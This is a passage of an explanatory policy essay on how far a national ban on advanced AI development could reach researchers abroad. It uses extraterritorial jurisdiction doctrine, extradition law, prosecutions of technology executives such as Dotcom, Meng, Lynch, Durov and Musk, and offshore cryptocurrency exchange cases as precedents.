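Congress could write an AI law in the same way, since nationality is a recognised basis for criminal jurisdiction. An American who moved to Abu Dhabi to continue banned work would still be breaking American law. But the law would stop applying to a Chinese or French researcher who went home and gave up a green card, which is easier to give up than citizenship.

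### Where AI researchers work

That exception would be large. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that American institutions employed 42% of the top fifth of researchers in 2022, more than institutions in any other country. Slightly more of these US-based researchers had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. All 11 new researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence team in mid-2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China.

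Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed so far, through years of visa disputes and suspicion of Chinese scientists. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. However, Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. China also depends less than it once did on researchers returning from abroad. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

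The tax estimates give a rough sense of how researchers might respond to the threat of prosecution. Suppose a researcher keeps $600,000 of a $1 million salary after tax and would pay $10 million to avoid a conviction. If continuing banned work carries a 2% chance of conviction each year, the risk is equivalent to losing $200,000 a year, a third of take-home pay. If superstars responded to that risk as they do to a tax, the average country would lose about a third of its foreign superstars and about 1% of its domestic ones. This calculation applies the estimates to a much larger change than those they came from. It also overstates the loss, because researchers would owe a tax in any job in the country but could avoid the risk of conviction by switching to work that isn't banned.

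Many staff would probably take that option, since they have less to gain from the forbidden project than a founder with a large shareholding. Researchers value their collaborators highly, so their decisions would depend on one another. If a few admired people refused to go, others would have less reason to leave, but the old laboratory would lose much of its appeal if a group left together.

The United States may lose more people who never come than people who leave, as with the foreign bankers who turn down jobs in London. A doctoral student in Beijing or Paris could read about a 20-year maximum sentence and take a job at home, even if the work in California would have been legal. A narrow, clearly drafted offence would reduce this loss more than an exit restriction could.

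## Prosecuting technology executives across borders

Someone who has left a country can still go to prison there if its law covers what they do abroad and its prosecutors can bring them to court. A government may have legal authority over someone it cannot arrest, or it may hold a suspect whose conduct abroad the statute does not cover.

### When a state can punish conduct abroad

The least disputed ground for prosecution is territory. A state can punish crimes committed inside its borders, including those planned there and completed elsewhere. It can also prosecute conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. On this basis, American prosecutors charged executives of AU Optronics, a Taiwanese company, who met competitors in Taipei hotels to fix the price of display panels for computers sold in the United States.

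A state can also regulate its own citizens wherever they live. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, had moved to France by the time prosecutors in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal of the 1920s wanted him as a witness. He ignored two subpoenas, and a court in Washington fined him $60,000 and took the money from his American property. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932 because a citizen living abroad still has to obey American law.

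Finally, under the protective principle, a state can punish foreigners abroad for acts that threaten its security or basic functions, such as forging its passports. A ban on superintelligence might fall under this principle, since its supporters believe such a system would endanger Americans wherever anyone built it. Other governments would probably accept that argument less readily than one based on territory or nationality, because almost any powerful technology could threaten someone abroad.

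Even when international law would allow a prosecution, an American court has to decide whether Congress meant the statute to apply outside the country. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank in New York over shares they had bought in Australia, because part of the alleged fraud took place at a subsidiary in Florida. The Supreme Court held that federal statutes apply only at home unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and dismissed the case. *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) turned this presumption into a test with two steps:

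1. The court looks for a clear indication that the statute applies abroad. If it finds one, the statute applies there, within whatever limits Congress set.
2. If it finds none, the court asks where the conduct that most concerned Congress took place. If that was in the United States, the court can apply the statute even though other parts of the story happened abroad.

Those were civil cases. In criminal cases, federal courts have often relied instead on *United States v. Bowman* (1922). Bowman and his associates had planned to charge a government-owned shipping company for 1,000 tons of fuel oil in Rio de Janeiro when its ship had taken on only 600. The statute against defrauding the government did not mention conduct abroad, but the Supreme Court applied it because people can cheat the government as easily in a foreign port as at home. The Court said that statutes on ordinary crimes against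 private people and their property apply abroad only if Congress expressly says so.

Scholars disagree about how much of *Bowman* courts should keep. *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes* (2018) calls it an anachronism and criticizes federal courts for rarely applying the presumption in criminal cases. It argues that Congress, not judges, must define crimes in advance. *The Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* would keep the *Bowman* rule for American citizens accused of directly injuring the United States, but let foreign defendants rely on the presumption. It acknowledges that this might not help foreigners much, because statutes against such injuries are the most likely to overcome the presumption anyway. On either view, a legislature that wants to punish AI development abroad should say so in the statute.

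### How extradition works

Extradition usually depends on a treaty. The United States has treaties with more than a hundred countries, but not with China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors send a request through diplomatic channels, and the other country's police arrest the suspect. A judge then checks whether the request meets the treaty's requirements, and a minister usually makes the final decision. In most democracies the suspect can challenge both decisions in higher courts.

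Dual criminality requirements, other countries' reluctance to recognise extraterritorial jurisdiction, and exemptions for nationals and political offences complicate extradition for crimes abroad (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

To test for dual criminality, courts generally compare the conduct and ignore the name of the offence. The United States sought Ian Norris, the British former head of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, for fixing prices. Britain had made price-fixing a crime only in 2003, after the conduct in question, so in 2008 the House of Lords refused to surrender him for it. But American prosecutors had also accused him of obstructing their investigation, which was a crime in both countries. Britain extradited him for that in 2010, and he received 18 months in prison.

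Many countries, including France, China and the United Arab Emirates, generally refuse to extradite their own citizens, although they may prosecute them at home. Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan and a Lebanese citizen, escaped trial in Japan by fleeing in December 2019 to Lebanon, which does not extradite its citizens. He has had to stay there because Interpol circulated a notice asking other countries to arrest him.

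The political-offence exemption mainly protects people accused of crimes such as treason and sedition, so it seldom helps a business executive directly. But in many countries a court or minister can refuse an extradition request that seems politically motivated, which is why executives often describe the case against them as political, whatever the charge.

A suspect who is safe from extradition at home may still be arrested while travelling abroad. Most extradition treaties allow an urgent arrest before the full request arrives, so even a stopover can give police enough time.

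### Four prosecutions

The four best-known cases against technology executives differ greatly in how the prosecuting state reached the accused and how long it took.

| Executive | Main accusations | Arrest | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload | Copyright conspiracy, racketeering and fraud (United States) | Home near Auckland, January 2012 | More than 13 years | New Zealand ordered his surrender in 2024, and its High Court upheld the order in 2025 |
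| Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of Huawei | Bank and wire fraud (United States) | Vancouver airport, December 2018 | 2 years and 10 months | Agreement with prosecutors, return to China |
| Mike Lynch, founder of the software company Autonomy | Fraud and conspiracy (United States) | London, February 2020 | 5½ years from indictment to verdict | Surrender in May 2023, acquittal in June 2024 |
| Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram | Complicity in crimes by Telegram users, refusal to give information to the authorities (France) | Le Bourget airport near Paris, August 2024 | More than 2 years so far | Investigation still open in July 2026 |

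Dotcom ran Megaupload through a Hong Kong company and lived in New Zealand, but the service rented servers in Virginia, which gave American prosecutors a territorial connection to the case. They shut the site down on the day of the raid. A federal court later let the government take tens of millions of dollars from Dotcom and his co-defendants, partly because they were staying out of the country to avoid trial. The United States destroyed the company and took much of its money without its founder in custody.

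Extraditing Dotcom himself was far harder. New Zealand's courts spent years on whether the American copyright charges matched any local crime, and in 2020 its Supreme Court ruled that 12 of the 13 counts did. In January 2013, exactly a year after the raid and while on bail, Dotcom launched another file-storage service, Mega. Two colleagues eventually pleaded guilty in New Zealand and served their sentences there. The case also embarrassed New Zealand, whose prime minister, John Key, apologised in 2012 after the country's signals intelligence agency spied on Dotcom illegally.

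Lynch sold Autonomy to Hewlett-Packard for about $11 billion in 2011. American prosecutors accused him of inflating its revenue to deceive the buyer. Most of the conduct took place in Britain, where the Serious Fraud Office had closed its own investigation for lack of evidence. British law allows a judge to block extradition when much of the alleged crime happened in Britain and a trial abroad would not serve justice, but Lynch could not persuade a judge to block his. Britain extradited him four and a half years after his indictment, and he spent another 13 months confined to a house in San Francisco under a guard he paid for. A jury then acquitted him of every charge.

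These two cases suggest that delay helps suspects who expect to lose but hurts those who expect to win. Dotcom gained more than a decade in New Zealand and spent much of it in business, while Lynch lost five years to a prosecution that failed. Dotcom's case is more worrying for an AI ban, because a developer fighting extradition could finish several generations of models during the appeals, unless the local court made stopping development a condition of bail.

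Meng's case was about Huawei's business in Iran. American prosecutors said that at a 2013 meeting in Hong Kong she had misled HSBC about Huawei's control of a company that traded there, exposing the bank to penalties under American sanctions. Police arrested her while she was changing planes in Vancouver. Her lawyers pointed out that Canada had no comparable sanctions, so the conduct would not have harmed a bank there. In May 2020 Judge Heather Holmes ruled that the essence of the accusation was lying to a bank, which is fraud in Canada too. A prosecutor can sometimes satisfy dual criminality by charging the deception that surrounds an activity when the activity itself is legal in the arresting country.

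Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It held them for more than 1,000 days and freed them in September 2021, on the same day that Meng went home under an agreement to defer and eventually drop the charges against her. China also blocked canola shipments from two large Canadian exporters. Canada suffered most of the harm from a prosecution that the United States had wanted. Another country might hesitate to arrest the head of an Emirati or Chinese AI company at Washington's request.

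Durov left Russia in 2014 after refusing to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters, and he later settled in Dubai, where Telegram has its headquarters. He became a French citizen in 2021, and France did not need to extradite him because he flew there himself. He faced preliminary charges for allegedly allowing crimes on Telegram, including drug trafficking and the spread of child sexual abuse material (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*). Judges set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France. They let him visit Dubai in March 2025 and lifted the last travel restrictions that November.

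The judges questioned Durov for a fourth time in July 2026, for six hours, according to *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте* on the Ukrainian news site KP.UA. His lawyers said that nothing had emerged in nearly two years to support the charges. They plan to challenge the proceedings in French and European courts, according to *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026) in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета.

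A month after Durov's arrest, with the case still open, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users suspected of crimes in response to valid legal requests. By its own count, it answered four French requests in the first quarter of 2024 and 673 in the last. Durov attributed the rise in European requests to police starting to use the right contact address, which may partly explain it. But the arrest probably also had an effect, which would not have depended on Telegram having managers or servers in France.

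All four prosecutions relied on offences that are fairly common around the world, such as fraud and complicity in distributing illegal material, so none involved a crime that only one country recognised. The cases are also famous because prosecutors arrested someone, so they are little evidence of how often executives avoid arrest.

### The French investigation of X and Elon Musk

Musk has so far avoided Durov's position by not going to France. The Paris prosecutor's office says the investigation began in January 2025, when a member of parliament and a senior official reported suspicions that the algorithm of the social network X was being used for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). It grew after Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI, produced posts denying the Holocaust and sexual images of real people without their consent. Investigators searched X's Paris offices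 in February 2026 (PBS, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, 2026).

Prosecutors then invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews on 20 April. Neither appeared, and Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026) notes that they had no obligation to attend. The US Justice Department had already refused to help. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Petrequin, the department sent the French authorities a letter accusing them of using criminal law to regulate an American company and calling the proceeding politically charged.

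On 7 May the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026), the status Durov has had since 2024. The office's list of suspected offences includes spreading sexual deepfakes and denying crimes against humanity using Grok, so French prosecutors want to hold the head of an AI developer personally responsible for what a model produced. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

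The case has moved slowly since. The child-protection group e-Enfance announced in *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026) that it joined the case as a civil party in June. Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, who leads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk, this time in a book. This suggests that the judges had not yet agreed to one.

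France is unlikely to get Musk extradited. Its treaty with the United States allows Washington to surrender American citizens but does not require it to. Holocaust denial is legal in the United States, so a charge based on it would probably fail the dual criminality test. Spreading images of child abuse is a crime in both countries, but the Justice Department will not help gather evidence, so it is unlikely to hand him over.

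However, if the judges issued a European arrest warrant, any EU country where Musk landed would normally have to arrest him. EU courts decide on these warrants without a minister's approval, and for 32 categories of serious crime they do not check dual criminality if the maximum sentence is at least three years. These categories include sexual exploitation of children and computer crime. Countries that wanted to enforce a shared AI ban could adopt a similar arrangement, which would remove much of the delay seen in the Lynch and Dotcom cases.

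The diplomatic damage is already visible. In October the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders (Daily Sabah, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). Musk's lawyers can quote the remark when they argue that the case is political, even though it had no bearing on the evidence about Grok.

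If an American developer moved to the Gulf to escape American law, the United States would be in France's position. The host government would have invited the company, might own part of it, and could refuse to cooperate for much the same reasons the Justice Department gave.

### A bill that applies to Americans abroad

Congress can at least settle whether a statute applies abroad. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, that January, shortly after DeepSeek alarmed American investors. According to the summary in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, the bill would ban American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and the bill's text also covers individuals.

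Under the bill, a "United States person" may not intentionally conduct AI research or development inside China, or anywhere in the world for a Chinese company, university or government body. The term includes the people covered by the 2022 chip rule, as well as American organisations and any company they control, so an American developer could not avoid the ban by working through a foreign subsidiary. A clumsily drafted clause in the definition adds the words "wherever located or employed", but a court would hardly need it, because a ban on Americans doing research in China can only refer to conduct abroad. The bill would therefore satisfy the first step of the *RJR Nabisco* test.

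The penalties are less useful as a model. Individuals who break the research ban face a fine of up to $1 million and companies up to $100 million, and both lose federal contracts, licences and grants. The research offence carries no prison term, although the bill punishes illegal imports and exports of AI technology under the criminal provisions of export-control law, which include prison. Modern extradition treaties generally cover only offences punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. An American who did the forbidden research in Shanghai would therefore be breaking American law but could not be extradited for it, even if China were willing. A fine could still be collected from any property the researcher had left in the United States, as happened to Blackmer.

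The bill also defines AI broadly enough to include any automated process that uses computation to help make decisions, which could cover a spreadsheet used by an American accountant in Shanghai. *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, a legislative tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

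### An American engineer in Abu Dhabi

Suppose Congress bans training certain AI systems, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. An American engineer resigns from a laboratory in California, moves to Abu Dhabi and leads a banned training run for an Emirati company.

If the statute forbids any person to develop such a system, the engineer has a good defence. The Supreme Court has held that general words such as "any" do not overcome the presumption, so the phrase "person or entity" in the Sanders-Casar bill would probably not be enough by itself. Under the second step of the test, prosecutors would have to show that the conduct Congress cared about happened in the United States, but the training took place in Abu Dhabi. They could cite *Bowman* and argue that the ban protects the government itself, but a judge might well doubt that Congress had criminalised, without saying so, work that was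 legal where the engineer did it. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* notes a dearth of recent cases in this area.

The answer would change if the engineer had done part of the work before leaving. Recruiting the team or designing the training run in California could amount to conspiracy or an attempt there. Congress could also settle the question by following Hawley's approach and forbidding Americans to develop such systems anywhere in the world, which would make the engineer clearly guilty.

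Arresting the engineer is a separate problem. Emirati law permits extradition without a treaty, but only for conduct punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries, and the Emirates have no equivalent crime. American prosecutors would have a better chance if the engineer had copied model files from the old employer, because they could request extradition for theft of trade secrets, which the Emirates also treat as a crime. But under specialty, a common rule of extradition, they could try the engineer only for the theft unless the Emirates agreed to other charges. The sentence would probably be much shorter than 20 years.

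The Emirates can also deport a foreigner. In 2020 they expelled Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian social media celebrity known as Hushpuppi, to the United States, where he later pleaded guilty to money laundering. The State Department could make expulsion easier by cancelling the engineer's passport, which it can do once a court issues a felony warrant. The Emirates had no reason to protect Abbas, but they might value an engineer who was building their national AI industry. Since 2021 they have been able to give citizenship to selected foreign scientists and entrepreneurs, and they gave it to Durov that year. If the engineer became an Emirati citizen, the Emirates could not lawfully extradite them.

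The engineer would still have to be careful about travel. Returning to California for a funeral would mean arrest. As long as Britain had no equivalent law, the engineer would be fairly safe in London from a charge based only on the training ban, but not from a theft charge. If each trip to a country willing to make an arrest carried a 10% risk of arrest, four trips a year would bring the cumulative risk to 34% after one year and 72% after three. Keeping p(away) close to zero would mean giving up most foreign conferences and perhaps visits to family.

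If the engineer were French and had never had a green card, a law limited to United States persons would not apply to the work in Abu Dhabi. Congress could try to cover foreigners by relying on the danger to Americans, but other governments would be more likely to resist, and France would refuse to extradite a French citizen who went home. The United States could still prosecute the engineer for anything done in California before leaving, if it could make an arrest.

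If the host country had passed the same ban, dual criminality would no longer be an obstacle, and a country that refused to extradite the engineer could usually try the engineer itself. But an engineer who wanted to continue the work would have no reason to move there, so extradition for such a new crime would work best from the countries least attractive to someone fleeing the ban. In permissive countries, the United States would mainly have to wait for people to travel, charge them with other crimes or pressure the host government.

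## Offshore cryptocurrency exchanges and the prosecution of their founders

Cryptocurrency exchanges, the websites where people trade bitcoin and similar digital assets, are the closest precedent for an AI developer that registers in a permissive country but still serves customers everywhere. Several large exchanges chose where to register partly to avoid American financial regulation. The founders of two of them, BitMEX and Binance, still pleaded guilty in American courts, and President Trump pardoned them in 2025.

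The founders admitted breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial companies to verify their customers' identities, watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions. Identity checks cost money and put off customers who want to stay anonymous or start trading quickly, so an exchange that skips them can grow faster than one that complies. A wilful violation can carry up to five years in prison.

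### How an exchange goes offshore

The founders of an offshore exchange register its operating company somewhere with light regulation, such as the Seychelles or the Cayman Islands. Staff don't have to work there and can live in a dozen countries, and the exchange can rent its servers in another country.

Binance also avoided naming a headquarters. It started in China in 2017, left within months when China closed its domestic exchanges, operated from Japan for a time and announced a move to Malta in 2018. In 2020, Malta's regulator said it had never licensed the company. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had long treated the company as stateless, according to Fortune (2023). This left no national regulator clearly responsible for supervising it.

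To stay outside American law, an exchange also has to turn away American customers. Exchanges tend not to do this fully, because Americans trade a lot and their trading attracts other customers. Exchanges announced that they did not serve the United States and blocked American internet addresses, but left ways around the block. A customer could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, or open a new account in the name of a foreign company.

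### BitMEX

Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed founded BitMEX in 2014. It sold derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of bitcoin or another asset. On 1 October 2020 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced criminal charges against the three founders and Gregory Dwyer, their first employee. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the same day.

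BitMEX's operating company was registered in the Seychelles but had never had employees or operations there, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020). It had operated from New York, San Francisco, Milwaukee, Hong Kong, Singapore and Bermuda. At least 85,000 accounts with an American connection had deposited bitcoin worth more than $11 billion. Hayes and Reed were American citizens, and each held his share of BitMEX through an American company that owned property and bank accounts in the United States.

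Prosecutors also had to show that the founders had broken the law wilfully. In *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that all four men had known since 2015 that they had to check customers' identities if they served Americans. It also alleged that they had picked the Seychelles because they believed they could serve Americans from there without these checks, and that Hayes had boasted that bribing the authorities there cost only "a coconut". According to Anti-Money Laundering Law's *Bitcoin exchange owners charged by CFTC and US DoJ*, the CFTC alleged that BitMEX had also looked for a "favourable jurisdiction" among the Isle of Man, Jersey and Gibraltar.

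When Hayes and Delo pleaded guilty in February 2022, the same office's *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations* called BitMEX's 2015 withdrawal from the American market a sham. Delo let one American customer keep trading because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin", and falsified the record of where that customer lived.

As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains, BitMEX came under the Act because it kept offices in the United States and took orders from people there. Prosecutors therefore did not have to rely on extraterritorial jurisdiction. The exchange's registration in the Seychelles made no difference, just as having an Irish parent company would make no difference for an AI developer in California.

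Police arrested Reed in Massachusetts on the day prosecutors announced the charges. Delo surrendered in March 2021, and a court released him on a $20 million bond and let him return to Britain, according to *BitMEX's Arthur Hayes Surrendered and Released as Planned*. Hayes, who was living in Singapore, surrendered in Hawaii that April and was freed on a $10 million bond under terms he had agreed to beforehand (Bloomberg's *Former BitMEX CEO Arthur Hayes Surrenders to Face U.S. Charges*, 2021). Dwyer was in Bermuda, where he faced extradition proceedings. All four pleaded guilty in 2022.

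None of the four went to prison. Hayes served six months of home confinement, as CryptoSlate's *Trump exonerates BitMEX co-founder in landmark anti-money laundering case* reports, and all four received 12 to 30 months of probation. Each founder agreed to pay $10 million in the criminal case and another $10 million to the CFTC. BitMEX settled civil claims for $100 million in 2021, pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a $100 million criminal fine in January 2025. These penalties come to $260 million at most, while BitMEX had earned more than $1 billion in fees by the time the CFTC sued. The founders could therefore still have made a large profit despite being prosecuted in the United States.

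### Binance

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* sets out what Binance, a much larger target, admitted in November 2023. The company had quickly become the world's biggest exchange, with more customers from the United States than from any other country. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate American exchange, Binance.US.

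Binance then worked to keep its most valuable American customers on the main exchange, because their trading made it easier for everyone else to buy and sell. Zhao and other executives planned to help them register new accounts for offshore companies and move their holdings into them. Employees also phoned American customers and encouraged them to submit information suggesting they lived elsewhere. From August 2017 to October 2022, Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users.

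Zhao told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". For years, customers could open a Binance account with only an email address, and Binance never filed a report of a suspicious transaction. It also knew that its software for matching buyers with sellers would pair Americans with customers in Iran, which American sanctions forbid, and the software did so in trades worth over $898 million.

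The CFTC had already sued Binance in March 2023, accusing it of a "calculated strategy of regulatory arbitrage" (quoted in The Trusted Professional). Zhao replied in a blog post, quoted by Forkast, that no other company had better systems for keeping Americans out. He wrote that Binance checked nationality, internet address, mobile carrier and bank details, among other things. Binance may have had all these checks by 2023, but eight months later it admitted that it had kept a substantial number of American customers after promising to block them.

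Binance pleaded guilty to conspiracy, operating an unlicensed money-transmitting business and breaking sanctions law. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an outside monitor for three years. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, resigned, and agreed to pay a $50 million fine and another $150 million to the CFTC. The settlement allowed Binance to keep operating (Bloomberg, *Binance Pleads Guilty, Pays $4.3 Billion to End Legal Woes*, 2023).

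The United States almost certainly could not have forced Zhao to appear. He lived in the United Arab Emirates and had become a citizen there. The day after he pleaded guilty in Seattle, prosecutors asked a judge to stop him from going home to await sentencing. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Motion for Review of Magistrate Judge's Ruling* (2023), they wrote that "the government would have little recourse" if he stayed away. They knew of no case in which the Emirates had extradited one of its citizens to the United States, and most of Zhao's fortune was also beyond the government's reach.

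Zhao's lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine replied in *Defendant's Opposition to Government's Motion for Review of Magistrate Judge's Ruling* (2023) that he had flown to the United States voluntarily, and that there would have been no settlement without that decision. He had told the court that he wanted to "close this chapter" and would not use his Emirati citizenship as protection. He had also offered a $175 million bond and already sent $15 million in cash. The judge still ordered him to stay in the continental United States, so nobody learned whether he would have come back a second time. In April 2024 he was sentenced to four months in prison, though prosecutors had asked for three years.

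Zhao returned on favourable terms, so his case does not prove that American law can reach anyone. Under his plea agreement, he could expect 10 to 18 months in prison, and his company could keep operating. An AI executive in Abu Dhabi who faced up to 20 years, and whose company would have to stop its main work, would have much less reason to return. Prosecutors could offer a shorter sentence, but under a ban they could hardly let the company continue that work.

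### FTX and Do Kwon

Sam Bankman-Fried moved his exchange, FTX, from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, soon after the Bahamas passed a law for licensing such businesses. FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw money that his trading firm had taken. Bahamian police arrested him a month later at the request of the United States. He agreed to extradition and was in American custody nine days after his arrest. A jury convicted him of defrauding customers, investors and lenders, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as Coin360 reports. The Bahamas kept some control over the case. American prosecutors dropped a campaign-finance charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it.

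Do Kwon, a South Korean, created a cryptocurrency called TerraUSD, whose failure in May 2022 wiped out about $40 billion. Police in Montenegro arrested him in March 2023 as he tried to fly to Dubai on a forged passport. South Korea and the United States both requested his extradition, and Montenegro's courts and ministers argued until the end of 2024 over which country should get him. He then pleaded guilty in New York and was sentenced in December 2025 to 15 years in prison.

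| Founder | Where he was when charged | How he came before an American court | Time from charges | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed (BitMEX) | Massachusetts | Arrest | Same day | 18 months' probation |
| Delo (BitMEX) | Outside the United States | Surrender | 5 months | 30 months' probation |
| Hayes (BitMEX) | Asia | Surrender | 6 months | 6 months' home confinement, 2 years' probation |
| Zhao (Binance) | Emirates | Flew in to plead guilty | 1 week | 4 months in prison |
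| Bankman-Fried (FTX) | Bahamas | Extradition | About 2 weeks | 25 years in prison |
| Kwon (TerraUSD) | Montenegro | Extradition | 21 months | 15 years in prison |

Bankman-Fried and Kwon, the two men who received long sentences, were extradited, while those who came voluntarily could expect short sentences. The two had also left many angry victims in many countries, so the Bahamas and Montenegro had little reason to protect them. Breaking a foreign ban on training AI might not leave any victims.

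### What gave prosecutors their hold

The exchanges came under American law mainly because they had American customers, but that alone did not bring anyone to court. Reed was easy to arrest because he lived in the United States. Hayes was an American living in Asia. If he had stayed away, he would have given up his home country and risked arrest whenever he travelled. He was living in Miami by the time he pleaded guilty.

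Some exchanges depended on dollars more than others. BitMEX took deposits in bitcoin, so it could serve customers without an American bank. But most large financial businesses eventually need dollars, and banks everywhere are wary of clients under US Treasury sanctions. FTX had also raised money from American investors, who became victims of the fraud, and this gave prosecutors another connection to the United States.

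Prosecutors had leverage even over companies whose founders stayed abroad, because those companies wanted to do business openly in America. OKX, run through a Seychelles company, had once claimed to avoid the American market. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty to operating without a licence and agreed to pay more than $500 million, largely, it seems, to clear the way into that market. Two months later it opened an exchange for American customers, with an American headquarters in California.

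An AI developer would have the same reason to settle if a law let it return after paying a fine and changing its practices. A permanent ban would remove that reason.

### The founders and business that stayed offshore

Some founders never appeared before an American judge. Prosecutors charged Chun Gan and Ke Tang, the Chinese founders of the exchange KuCoin, in March 2024. The company pleaded guilty in January 2025 and agreed to pay nearly $300 million. The founders agreed to forfeit about $2.7 million each and give up their roles, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the two men complied. The United States charged Aleksandr Mira Serda in 2025 over the Russian-linked exchange Garantex. He was still at large that August, when the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest.

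The prosecutions also did not bring the industry to the United States. Weiss (2025) noted in *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao* that Binance was still the world's largest exchange two years after its guilty plea. Prosecutors had changed how it operated, and it now had an American monitor, but they had not moved its business to the United States or broken it up. They had also been slow, since Binance had operated for six years before its plea, and BitMEX for about as long before the charges.

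People who say that strict enforcement drove talent abroad usually cite figures from Electric Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies. The firm tracks contributors to open-source projects and locates them from their public profiles. The American share of these developers fell from 40% in 2017 to 29% in 2022, according to the firm's figures in BitKE's *U.S. Share of Blockchain Developers is Shrinking* (2023). Fortune (2024) reported about 26% for 2023, and Electric Capital's *Asia Leads in Crypto Developers While the U.S. Continues to Lose Ground* (2024) put it at 19%.

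Electric Capital's data show almost four times as many active developers at the end of 2022 as in January 2018. Over that period the American share fell from about 40% to about 29%. On these figures, the number of American developers almost tripled, and their share fell because the number elsewhere grew faster. The falling share therefore does not mean that developers left.

The pattern of growth doesn't suggest that developers were looking for friendlier laws either. India's share tripled from 2% to 6%, even though the country's central bank had cut exchanges off from the banking system for two years and the government began taxing cryptocurrency gains at 30% in 2022. The share in Europe, excluding Britain, stayed at 29%. A commentary in Fortune (2023) blamed American policy for a "migration of developer talent" but acknowledged that the industry's spread around the world explained part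 of the change.

The figures for 2023 give more support to the claim that developers moved abroad. The worldwide number of active developers fell from about 29,600 to 22,266. Combined with the change in the American share, this implies that the number fell by about a third in the United States and a fifth elsewhere. Some of the American developers who dropped out of the count may have emigrated, but many had probably stopped working on cryptocurrency after prices crashed and FTX failed.

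All these numbers are rough. In 2022 Electric Capital could identify a country for only 4,898 of 55,315 contributors, or about 9%. People who move may not update their profiles, which would hide emigration, and the firm's methods may miss developers in China, India and Brazil. As a check, the firm used the time zones recorded when developers submitted code, and found that the share in the Americas had fallen below 30%. But time zones cannot separate the United States from Canada or much of Latin America. The 2024 figure draws on a larger sample of profiles, so the drop from 26% to 19% in one year may partly reflect a change in the data.

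### Fear of prison or unclear rules

Electric Capital blamed the decline on the lack of clear policy and did not mention prosecutions. For years American regulators disagreed about which digital tokens counted as securities, and developers could not easily find out whether launching one was legal. The firm argued that clearer rules would bring more of these jobs to the United States, Blockworks reported. This complaint differs from the one people make about criminal liability, because how clear a law is does not determine how severe its penalties are.

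The timing also suggests that fear of prison was not the main cause. The American share was falling by about two percentage points a year from 2017, three years before prosecutors charged anyone at BitMEX. The best-known American case against cryptocurrency developers began in August 2023, when much of the decline had already happened. It concerned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. Moving to Europe would not have guaranteed safety from arrest, since Dutch police had arrested another Tornado Cash developer in Amsterdam a year earlier.

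The exchange founders had less excuse for confusion. Delo said after his pardon that prosecutors had used an "obscure, antiquated law" against him and that BitMEX had been used to send "inconsistent regulatory signals", according to *President Trump Pardons Arthur Hayes, 2 Other BitMEX Co-Founders*. Cryptocurrency regulation was certainly inconsistent, but someone who falsifies a customer's country of residence understands fairly well what the rule requires. Zhao admitted knowing that Binance had to check identities and that it would lose customers by doing so. Both exchanges went offshore to keep those customers and avoid compliance costs, and the criminal risk came mostly from continuing to serve Americans after the move.

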